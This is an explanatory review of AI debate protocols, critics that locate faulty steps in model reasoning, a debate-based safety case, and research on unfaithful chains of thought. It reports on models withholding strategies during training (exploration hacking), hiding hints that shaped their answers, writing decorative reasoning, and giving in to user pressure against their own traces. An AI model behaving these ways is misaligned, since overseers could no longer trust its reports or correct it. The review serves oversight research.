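A chain in which every step must be right is much less stable. If such an argument has *q* parts, making one of them fail at random gives each part a 1/*q* chance of failing but always makes the conclusion fail, so *ρ* = *q*. The number of debates a trainer must run to get a useful signal grows roughly as *ρᵈ*, where *d* is the number of levels. Halving a 1,024-step chain ten times gives *ρ* = 2 and *d* = 10, so *ρᵈ* = 1,024, which is no better than picking steps at random. Mathematical traces often have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked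 proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The main theorem shows that Alice can earn at least a known minimum reward on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. It also shows that if she is dishonest, some Bob can limit her average reward using only moderately more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore useful only when arguments are stable, and an unstable argument loses whether it is true or false. This makes the protocol cautious, but it doesn't help the judge tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones.

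The second half proves that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, because the construction in the proof needs the true answers. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, criticise debate for assuming that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They design protocols with a single prover and no opponent. One family of these protocols works when the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong human judgements, because the judge can then check just a sample of the judgements. In the most efficient version, a conclusion that tolerates errors in 1% of the judgements needs on the order of 100 checks. So arguments still need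 to be robust even without an opponent, and a chain that fails if any single step is wrong is again the hard case.

### What a safety case would still have to prove

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025 UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of one based on debate. It imagines an AI company using a model for its own research, inside a data centre with no outside connection. The developer would have to defend four claims:

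- Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A model that plays this well gives wrong answers no more than a small, known fraction of the time.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
- Errors that rare can't add up to an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Training might also settle on mediocre play even if the model isn't deliberately holding back.

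In small experiments, prover-estimator debate has fallen far short of the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play it about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. They attribute these results to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because most of the work used a model with one billion parameters, the largest model had eight billion, and the debates were shallow. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

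Another concern is that debaters may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

The second claim depends on stable arguments and good human judgement. UK AISI left the evidence for stability blank in its sketch. Random human errors should average out over training, but shared biases won't. Lechner and colleagues also prove that even rare errors by the judge can lead a learner to make many more mistakes. In some of their problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes *d* mistakes in total, but if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the learner is forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*.

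The last two claims hold only where a few mistakes do little damage, because training has to catch errors after they happen. UK AISI concludes that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch, which is mainly useful for showing which results are missing.

### Does the argument have to be the model's real reasoning?

None of these protocols requires Alice's argument to describe how she reached her answer. Correct working is enough for the judge, even if Alice filled it in afterwards, as with the ticket price copied from a note. Irving and colleagues stress that debate doesn't restrict how the debaters work internally. They compare debate with Go, where a novice can tell who won from the final score without knowing how either program chose its moves.

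Barnes and Christiano argue that an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from its own reasoning, because that reasoning relied on intuitions or shortcuts the judge has no reason to trust. They considered treating such a mismatch as a sign of obfuscation but rejected the idea for this reason.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also needs the written steps to be valid, but not necessarily faithful to Alice's private reasoning. It compares its protocols to process-based feedback, which means supervising how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, but the process in question is a procedure that the judge would endorse. Bob wins by showing that a written step departs from this procedure, and nobody checks whether Alice followed it in private.

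That conclusion fails when the question is about the model itself. Suppose a model recommends a supplier, and the dispute is over whether a hidden instruction in the prompt influenced it. The trace reads "I chose this supplier because it is cheaper". The supplier may well be cheaper. Bob can narrow the dispute to the word "because", but the judge has nothing to check it against. In the ledger dispute, the judge could look at entry 700. Here, the judge would need to look at the model's internal computation, which the record doesn't contain. Rerunning the model without the instruction could help settle the dispute, but that evidence would come from the experiment, not the trace.

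Even for questions about the world, an unfaithful trace is harmless only if Bob can find the relevant evidence himself. The 2023 protocols give both debaters the same input and the same access to human judgement. In practice, Alice may have run a search or an experiment that Bob can't see, and left out an unfavourable result. Every step she wrote could then be true and the conclusion still wrong, unless the steps amount to a proof. A faithful trace would be more likely to mention that result.

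A faithful record might also help Bob find faults. Barnes and Christiano attribute obfuscation partly to arguments structured very differently from a model's own concepts, so that what the model knows doesn't help it locate the error. If Alice's record followed her actual reasoning, a similar model might find it easier to criticise. This is a conjecture, and no theorem here requires it, but it bears on whether the opponent is as capable as assumed.

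The safety case sketch sets faithfulness aside too, since it defines honesty as giving correct answers. But it still requires assurance that the model hasn't held back strategies during training. Debate alone can't provide that assurance, because a model that was holding back could also hold back in the debate. UK AISI strongly expects that researchers will need new methods for looking inside the model.

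## How well do critics find the faulty step?

In the ledger dispute, Bob could lead the judge to the wrong entry because he had done all the additions himself. A critic of a model's reasoning usually knows less. It has to read another model's argument, decide whether anything in it is wrong, and say where. How well critics do this depends on the kind of text they read and on whether they are given the right answer.

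Identifying the faulty step matters more in a debate than in ordinary grading, because the judge may check only the step the critic points to. Most oversight research has measured whether judges reach the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that this research has paid far less attention to whether judges identify the real problem. A judge can reach the right verdict without doing so, by rejecting a bad solution for a bad reason.

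### Scoring a critic

The usual test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A critic receives a problem and a solution with steps numbered from 0. It must return the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if every step is correct.

The test covers only the earliest error because the steps after it are hard to classify. Suppose a model pricing the six tickets writes 6 × 4 = 26 and then 60 + 26 = 86. The addition is correct but the total is wrong, so reasonable people could label the second line correct or incorrect.

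Critics can miss real errors or object to sound work. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* calls the first mistake under-critical and the second over-critical. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of faulty solutions that a critic flags. A critic can easily get perfect recall by objecting to everything. DeepSeek-V4 Flash came close to doing this when Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. It flagged 94.5% of all the solutions, so it caught 97.2% of the faulty ones but passed only 7.8% of the sound ones.

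Researchers have two common ways to stop such a critic from looking good. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound solutions passed. By this measure DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 0.525, when tossing a coin would score 0.5. The alternative is the harmonic mean. If *a* is the critic's accuracy on faulty solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, the score is

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

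In ProcessBench, *a* is the share of faulty solutions for which the critic names exactly the right step. A critic with accuracies of 90% and 10% would have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

A localisation score also needs a guessing baseline for comparison. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) covers logs of AI agents doing scientific work. In 68.1% of the 116 logs with errors, the first error came at the first step, so a critic that always named that step would score 68.1% on those logs without reading them. This pattern is partly an artefact of the software that ran the agents, which usually made the first step a tool call.

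### Tidy solutions in mathematics

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and people with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first error. In one problem, a model has to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. QwQ-32B-Preview, acting as the critic, tested the identity with 30°, saw that it failed, and identified the paragraph containing the error.

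The best critic in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-mini, with an average score of 87.9 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Process reward models did worse, with 42.1 for the best one then available and 56.5 for one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels. Zheng and colleagues attribute the earlier models' weakness partly to their training labels, which estimated how often a step led to the right final answer. Those estimates are a poor guide to whether a step is valid on hard problems. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest set.

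The solutions were tidier than most real records. Zheng and colleagues removed the models' own line breaks and had another model divide the text into more even steps. They also discarded about 30% of the solutions during labelling, mostly because too few annotators agreed on where the first error was, so the critics weren't tested on many of the cases that people would dispute most.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from stronger models' work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote exam-style proofs for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. The test includes 200 of these proofs, with 1,860 steps in total. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps and marked 780 as incorrect.

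GPT-5, the best critic, scored 69.7 at naming the first error and 89.5 at the easier task of saying whether a solution contained one. A process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 here, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker critics failed because they approved almost every step. In one proof, Gemini showed that an equality held at a single point and then asserted that it held generally. A mid-sized open model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

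More thinking time helped. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B labelled every step, its score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over many quick attempts made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that several quick readings can't replace a careful one because checking a proof is a sequential task.

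Each of the three models also checked its own proofs. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. If the model had approved every step, the two shares would be equal, so the difference reflects some ability to catch mistakes. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which needs critics that can find errors in work as good as their own.

Newer models appear to do better, but the published figures are hard to compare. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini finds around 90% of the errors in Hard2Verify with an ordinary prompt. That figure is recall over all the faulty steps, so it can't be compared with GPT-5's 69.7 for identifying the first one. On a benchmark of longer and harder texts, the ordinary prompt did much worse than the paper's own method.

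In a debate, a critic searches for errors and a judge checks them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides the work similarly between a component that proposes possible errors and another that decides whether each error is real and invalidates the solution. The results suggest that assessing one proposed error is easier than assessing a whole solution. This supports the hope that a judge could settle a dispute over a solution it couldn't grade alone, as long as the critic proposes the right error.

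### A physics test with and without the answer

An answer key can make critics look better at checking reasoning than they are. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question, producing 237 solutions. The researchers told the models to write numbered steps with one operation in each. The paper calls these texts chains of thought, but they are visible solutions and don't include any private reasoning that came before them.

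The errors were the models' own rather than inserted, so the researchers located them by producing two independent sets of labels. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 then made its own annotations, which Claude saw before giving a final verdict. The lead author combined the two sets and, where they disagreed, did not see which source had proposed which label.

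The final labels put the solutions into three groups:

- 130 had a correct answer and no error.
- 83 had a wrong answer.
- 24 had a correct answer but contained a false step.

Eight models then acted as critics (the paper calls them monitors). One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. Each critic read the solutions under several conditions, and the table gives the averages. Exact localisation is the share of the 107 faulty solutions for which the critic raised an objection and named the faulty step.

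| What the critic received | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The correct answer as well, described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The correct answer as well, certified as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| The certified answer, after a first verdict without it | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Critics varied widely around these averages. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.795, while the weakest critics did little better than chance. The low averages therefore understate what a strong critic can do, but they are still relevant to oversight, where the available critic may be weaker than the model it examines.

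With the certified answer, the critics became much better at detecting faulty solutions but only somewhat better at locating the error. The share of faulty solutions they missed fell from 38% to 17%, while the share in which they placed the error too late rose from 21% to 35%. One would expect this rise if they worked backwards from a wrong conclusion, but the experiment can't establish that they did.

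In fact, a program could do well here without reading any of the physics. Suppose it flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the certified one. It catches all 83 wrong answers, misses the 24 solutions with hidden errors, and never objects to a sound one. Its balanced accuracy is

(83/107 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.888

This is higher than both the critics' average with the certified answer and Fable 5's score without it. The program can't locate a single error.

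For critics, too, certification raised average recall on solutions with wrong answers, by 0.299. On the 24 solutions with correct answers but false steps, recall fell by 0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). So there is no evidence that the answer helped critics find errors it didn't expose, but the sample is too small to show that it hurt.

### Swapping the certified answer

The comparison so far uses different solutions, which might differ in other ways. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept the solutions fixed and changed only the answer they certified as correct. They used seven of the eight critics, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider fixes a setting that makes its output vary.

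In one version, critics were given 82 solutions with wrong answers and told that each solution's answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate and 0.389 lower than with no answer. Strong critics were no more resistant. For example, Fable 5's flag rate fell from 0.833 without an answer to 0.192 with the false one.

In 177 cases, a critic working without the answer had correctly identified the faulty step. Critics withdrew only two of these objections when they were given the true certificate, but they passed 98 of the same solutions when they were given the false one.

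The researchers also tried the reverse. They took 50 sound solutions and certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share flagged rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 cases where critics newly objected, they blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of the conclusion, although these steps contained no error by the study's labels.

Since the reasoning was identical in both conditions, only the supplied answer can have changed the verdicts, so the critics were at least partly checking the conclusion instead of the argument. As Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't necessarily irrational, because a reliable answer key is good evidence about whether a solution contains a mistake. But it is poor evidence about whether a particular equation is false, and the critics changed their verdicts on particular equations. When a critic believes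 the answer is wrong, its objection to a middle step may be a guess about where the mistake is.

False certificates can also arise by accident. When preparing the questions, the researchers closely reviewed 99 of them and judged 16 of the official answers wrong or physically defective. A critic with the original answer key would have had reason to approve a faulty solution that reached the same wrong answer.

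The figures without an answer key are more relevant to debate, which is meant for questions where no key exists. Even without a key, a capable critic can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Although the study doesn't test this, a critic that gets the wrong answer may look for a fault in a sound argument, much as the critics did when they received a false certificate.

### The correct answers with false steps

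The 24 solutions with correct answers and false steps are the closest match to the case that worries safety researchers, in which an acceptable result hides a bad process. Yeadon and colleagues classified each error by its role in the solution:

- Eight errors were in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before the conclusion.
- Seven were in supplementary claims that the answer didn't need.
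- Seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that left the requested answer unchanged.
- Two were failures in the main argument.

In one of the seven harmless calculations, the model put the same extra factor in two places, and the two cancelled out. One of the two serious failures was on a question partly about whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that an amplitude decreases and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, so the answer was right, but the argument was about the wrong quantity.

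Critics working without the answer caught about 45% of the exploratory errors and 88% of the serious ones. The second figure comes from only two solutions, too few to show that critics are good at spotting serious errors. The labels are also uncertain, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. None of the solutions was an attempt to deceive, so the results are little evidence of how critics would do against a model that deliberately hides a bad step behind a good answer. Most of the errors also wouldn't have mattered to someone who only wanted the answer.

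### Does checking one step at a time help?

A critic could check each step instead of giving one verdict on the whole solution. This gives it more chances to notice an error, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues tested a strict version in which critics saw each step and the ones before it, but nothing after it. Average balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614 and exact localisation from 0.261 to 0.196. Critics also missed more errors than when they read the complete solution. DeepSeek-V4 Flash objected to about 82% of the sound solutions. The researchers caution that this condition changed several things at once, including hiding the later text and requiring a verdict on every step.

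Hiding the later text from critics may be the main problem. Pandit and colleagues showed critics the whole solution and told them either to name the first error directly or to label every step and take the first one marked wrong. Labeling every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but some weaker critics got worse. The score of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

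Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that an early mistake sometimes becomes visible only through its consequences. A critic working forwards may accept the mistaken step and reject a later one that only inherits the error. Their method also checks whether each step is a valid basis for the next. It then rewrites the suspect steps to see which repair removes the inconsistency.

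On 400 grade-school math solutions from ProcessBench, even ordinary forward checking usually beat reading the whole solution once. With Qwen2.5-32B, forward checking raised the share of errors located from 45.9% to 68.1%, while the share of error-free solutions accepted fell only from 98.5% to 94.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the single-reading results came from a public leaderboard, not from matched runs.

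The method of Wang and colleagues had less favourable results on medical reasoning with inserted errors. With the same model, it located 40.0% of the errors, up from 17.8% for a single reading. But it passed only 71.1% of the sound traces, compared with 98.7% for a single reading. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rises from about 30 to 51, while their ordinary average falls from about 58 to 56. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false accusation does. In a debate it might do a lot, since the judge has to deal with each objection.

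Reviewing small amounts at a time can also help when the text is a plan of action. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that showing a reviewer more of an agent's planned actions at once raised both correct and false rejections, largely because the reviewer couldn't yet see what the earlier actions had returned.

On this evidence, checking every step seems to help a capable critic that can still see the whole argument. When the critic is weaker or can't see the later text, much of the effect may be that it rejects more often.

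### People disagree about steps and errors

All of these scores depend on there being a correct step to name. In the physics study, six annotators first practised on 18 solutions. Pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact faulty step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if adjacent steps counted as a match. In the main study, the physicists and the AI debate named the same step in 51.4% of the cases where both named one.

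Some of the critics' poor localisation may therefore reflect uncertain labels. For 19 solutions, the physicists, the AI debate and the final labels all gave the same faulty step. On these, the critics' exact localisation without the answer was 0.382, compared with 0.261 overall, which is still low for errors clear enough that all three sources agreed. Accepting a neighbouring step as correct didn't reveal many near misses, because it raised the critics' success rate by less than that of random guesses.

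Different studies also use different rules:

- Yeadon and colleagues don't count a plausible claim as an error just because the solution fails to support it. Pandit and colleagues do penalise inadequate support, as an olympiad examiner would.
- Pandit and colleagues mark every step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, even if the derivation itself is valid.
- Yeadon and colleagues allow a model to try an approach and abandon it, but they count a false statement made along the way. How to treat exploration caused more disagreement than anything else in their practice round.

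Alice and Bob could exploit any of these ambiguities. If Bob says step 7 is wrong, Alice can reply that it follows correctly from step 4. If Bob says step 4 lacks a justification, she can call the omission harmless. The judge would need a rule for such cases before the debate begins.

However, Bob may not need to find the first error. To win an honest dispute about a proof, he needs a real error that the judge can confirm and that matters to the conclusion. Exact localisation is too strict a measure of this, since a critic gets no credit for finding a second genuine mistake. It can also be too lenient, because a critic might name the right step for the wrong reason. Recording whether the critic's explanation was correct would be more informative than either score.

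### Raw traces

Results on numbered solutions may not hold for raw traces, where the model may soon correct its first false statement. A critic can easily identify such a statement, but it may be useless as an objection.

The main test on raw traces is DeltaBench, from early 2025 (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*). It has 1,236 traces from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, averaging about 4,400 tokens each. Individual paragraphs were often too small to mean much, so GPT-4 grouped them into sections, about 16 per trace, and human annotators labelled each section. Critics had to find every faulty section.

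The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections (recall), but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty (precision). Its overall score, 40.8 out of 100, combines the two measures, so it isn't on the same scale as ProcessBench scores. The rankings of critics can still be compared. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best critic of tidy solutions a few months earlier, scored 19.9 on raw traces, below GPT-4o's 30.9.

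Critics did worse on longer traces, with a marked drop between traces of 1,000–3,000 tokens and those of 4,000–7,000. They were better at catching calculation errors than at catching bad strategies. DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at criticising its own traces than those of other models, which is a concern for debates in which one model plays both sides.

Today's critics are several generations newer and would probably do much better, but few studies seem to have tested them on raw traces with expert labels. This is a large gap in the evidence. One reason for it, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), is that researchers can't check natural-language traces mechanically, so they rarely test the traces' validity directly.

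*ARBOR* (2026) surveys methods for detecting repetition, overthinking and wrong steps, and finds that none of them records how a step depends on earlier ones. A critic of a raw trace needs that information to tell whether the model later used a false statement or dropped it.

People struggle with raw traces too. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said the reasoning was too long, repetitive and badly organised. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched. Some looked for errors in the initial plan, while others went straight to the key results or looked for signs that the model was stuck. A critic may therefore need to give a human judge the surrounding argument as well as the step number.

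### Outside mathematics and physics

In the tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's scores as a critic of raw traces were lowest on mathematics, at 37.6, followed by 42.2 on general reasoning, 43.1 on programming, and 45.5 on physics, chemistry and biology. The traces for each subject may have differed in length and difficulty, so these scores don't show that errors in science are easier to find.

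The clearer difference outside mathematics is that experts agree less. Recchia and colleagues had specialists review model-written arguments about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban, sentence by sentence. In surgery, at least one of the two reviewers objected to 1,077 of the 2,383 sentences, and 479 of those objections came from only one reviewer. In contract law, three lawyers reviewed each argument, and only one lawyer objected to 45 of the 149 sentences that drew any objection.

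Even the correct answer can be uncertain. For another part of the same collection, two clinicians separately answered 319 medical exam questions that the researchers had selected largely because GPT-4 got them wrong. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Neither chose the official answer on 97 of the questions. A critic's score on such questions may partly measure whether it shares the opinions of the person who wrote the answer key.

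The programming part of the collection shows that a critic can reach the right verdict with a bad explanation. GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether 648 programs worked, and reviewers found problems, such as factual mistakes or misleading statements, in 323 of the arguments that reached the correct conclusion. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result shows why a judge shouldn't take a correct verdict as proof that the critic found the real bug.

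Medicine also has kinds of error that mathematical benchmarks don't cover. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which uses 14 categories of clinical error, lists missed safety checks, skipped prerequisites and failures to consider enough alternative diagnoses. In many of these cases, every sentence in the reasoning could be true, and the error would be something the model left out.

Omissions are especially hard to find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and models looked for inserted errors in chains of reasoning about images, and both did worst when the error was missing information. A critic can quote a contradiction or an invented detail, but to object to an omission, the critic has to know what should have been there, and the judge has to know enough to agree.

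## In what ways can the decision lie outside the trace?

A critic who knows the subject may notice what a trace should have included and still be unable to see how the model decided. The model may settle on its answer before it finishes writing, or rely on something it never writes down. It may also reach one conclusion in the trace and then give a different answer.

### Settling on an answer early

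Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to find the step at which a model commits to its answer. They tested nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge and science. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state into a probability for each possible next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The internal and written signals agreed at 61.9% of steps on average.

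In one problem, a 14-billion-parameter model was asked which of five students had the highest average speed. After the first step, the lens gave the right name, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97. The model then wrote ten more steps, calculated the speeds correctly and answered Evelyn. A critic would find no fault in the arithmetic, but the model may not have used it to choose Evelyn.

Li and colleagues examined 314 traces in which text continued after the model had apparently committed to an answer. On average, this text made up 30.9% of the steps. The paper's more prominent figure, 58.0%, is the share of 168,302 recorded mismatches in which the probability of the correct answer barely moved between steps. It does not measure how much of their reasoning models write after deciding. The published criterion would also count steps where the answer already appears in the text but its internal probability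 is still low.

The lens also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one. And it may detect when a model is about to state an answer rather than when it has worked the answer out. In one trace, the probability of "16" stayed at zero while the model proved that an expression is at least 16. It rose to 1 only at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum value is 16.

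To test whether the late text affected the answer, the researchers cut traces off at one of these steps and asked the model for its answer. On logical deduction puzzles, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than when they cut at a nearby step. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the choice of step made no measurable difference. They conclude that the late text is mostly padding when the answer is simple, but that the model may still be using it on problems with heavy calculation.

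### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure the effect of each step separately. To calculate their True-Thinking Score, they make small random changes to the numbers in a step, stop the trace there and ask for the final result. They then see how much the model's confidence in its original answer has changed. They do this under two conditions:

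- With the earlier steps intact, the change in confidence shows whether the model needs this step.
- With the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, the change shows whether this step can lead the model to the answer without their support.

The score is the average size of the two changes. The altered condition helps detect whether the model uses steps that repeat earlier work. Suppose a model prices the six tickets by multiplication and then checks the total by adding £14 six times. With the multiplication intact, altering the check might lower the model's confidence in the £84 total only from 0.95 to 0.93. With the multiplication also altered, altering the check might lower it from 0.60 to 0.20. The score would be (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21, so the model uses the check, mainly as a backup.

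Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, which covers newer models, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on competition mathematics were decorative. The figure was about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and influential steps were mixed together, so a critic couldn't find the influential ones by looking in only one part of the trace.

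Some decorative steps were checks that the model wrote and then ignored. When the researchers corrupted the earlier steps, the model gave a wrong answer even though the check was correct. Adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it processed the check corrected about 51% of these cases at best. The wording of the check hadn't changed, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether a model is using a step.

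The score probably exaggerates how much of a trace is decorative. It is based on the answer the model would give immediately after a step, so a step that sets up an equation may score near zero because the model is still far from an answer. Regenerating the rest of the trace after each change would catch such delayed effects. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways. They also found that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, but the remaining steps may have contained results derived from the deleted ones.

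### Influences that the trace omits

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that pointed towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models' answers shifted towards the cued answer, and their explanations justified it without mentioning the cue. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, picked out the cases where the hint had changed the answer to the one it suggested, and found that the trace often didn't acknowledge the hint.

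The evidence in these experiments comes from comparing a model's responses to two prompts. In one case from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered E to a mathematics question. When the prompt suggested the correct answer, B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion.

Newer models still do this, but to very different degrees. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer. They placed a hint giving a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, counted how often the model adopted that answer without acknowledging the tag, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and only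 3 for gpt-oss-120b. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that concealed them most.

Training can make a model less likely to follow hints but more likely to conceal the ones it follows. Dhoot and colleagues tested public copies of OLMo 3 from successive stages of its training. The model followed hints most often after training on example answers, but it often described noticing the conflict and giving in. After further training on preferences between responses, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them, tending to rederive the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. Reinforcement learning then reduced hint-following further without making the model disclose more. The study covers one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

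People who read the same trace can disagree about whether it acknowledges a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of responses as faithful and another rated 82.6%. The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. A trace might say "the user thinks it is B" and then argue for B on other grounds, and a judge would need a rule to decide whether that counts as acknowledging the hint.

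### Answers that contradict the trace

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman studied models that reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. They asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included doubt, dismissal, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. In one case, after Qwen3-32B answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found, the user asked only "Are you sure?" The model worked through the options again, concluded in its trace that the answer was C, and told the user it was D.

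The researchers looked at the first time each initially correct answer turned wrong. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's trace still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of 67 such cases. It did so in 50.0% of 40 cases on a harder set covering many subjects, and in 32% of 25 cases on school arithmetic, where the answer is usually the last line of the working. GPT-4o served as a second judge on 100 of the mismatches. It agreed on the trace's conclusion in 86, disagreed in one, and found no clear conclusion in 13.

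Among general-knowledge questions where the model gave in, the share with a correct trace and a wrong answer fell to 12.8% when its thinking mode was turned off. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that a separate reasoning channel causes this mismatch. But thinking also cut the rate at which the model gave in from 30.1% to 12.0%. Multiplying the rates by the shares shows that, with thinking on, mismatches rose only from about 4% to 6% of these questions, while cases where both trace and answer were wrong fell from about 26% to 6%. Thinking mainly kept the model from abandoning the right conclusion in both the trace and the answer. The evidence for other models is thin, with 9 to 21 cases in each comparison.

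It isn't clear why the answer changes. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B right after its trace, the answer letter most likely to come next was correct in 84% of the mismatched cases. They suspect that the user's suggestion changes the answer while the model is writing its response.

A critic who can read the trace could prove this kind of mismatch by quoting the trace's conclusion beside the answer. But the judge shouldn't simply adopt that conclusion. When the researchers had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace, 56% of the rewrites on general-knowledge questions did harm and 13% corrected an error. By then the traces often contained both the correct answer and the one the user had been pushing.

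### Do hard tasks force the reasoning into the open?

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the hint experiments make traces look less informative than they are. A model can use a simple hint within a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces one token, so its trace can give some other justification. If the model needs more computation than one pass allows, it has to write intermediate results in the trace, where a reader can see them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also argued in 2025 that traces are informative about tasks too hard to do without written reasoning.

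In the ticket example, the note could read "answer: the 23rd prime number plus 1" instead of "answer: 84". A model that followed the note would probably have to list primes until it reached 83. A critic would then have good reason to ask why a calculation about tickets involved prime numbers.

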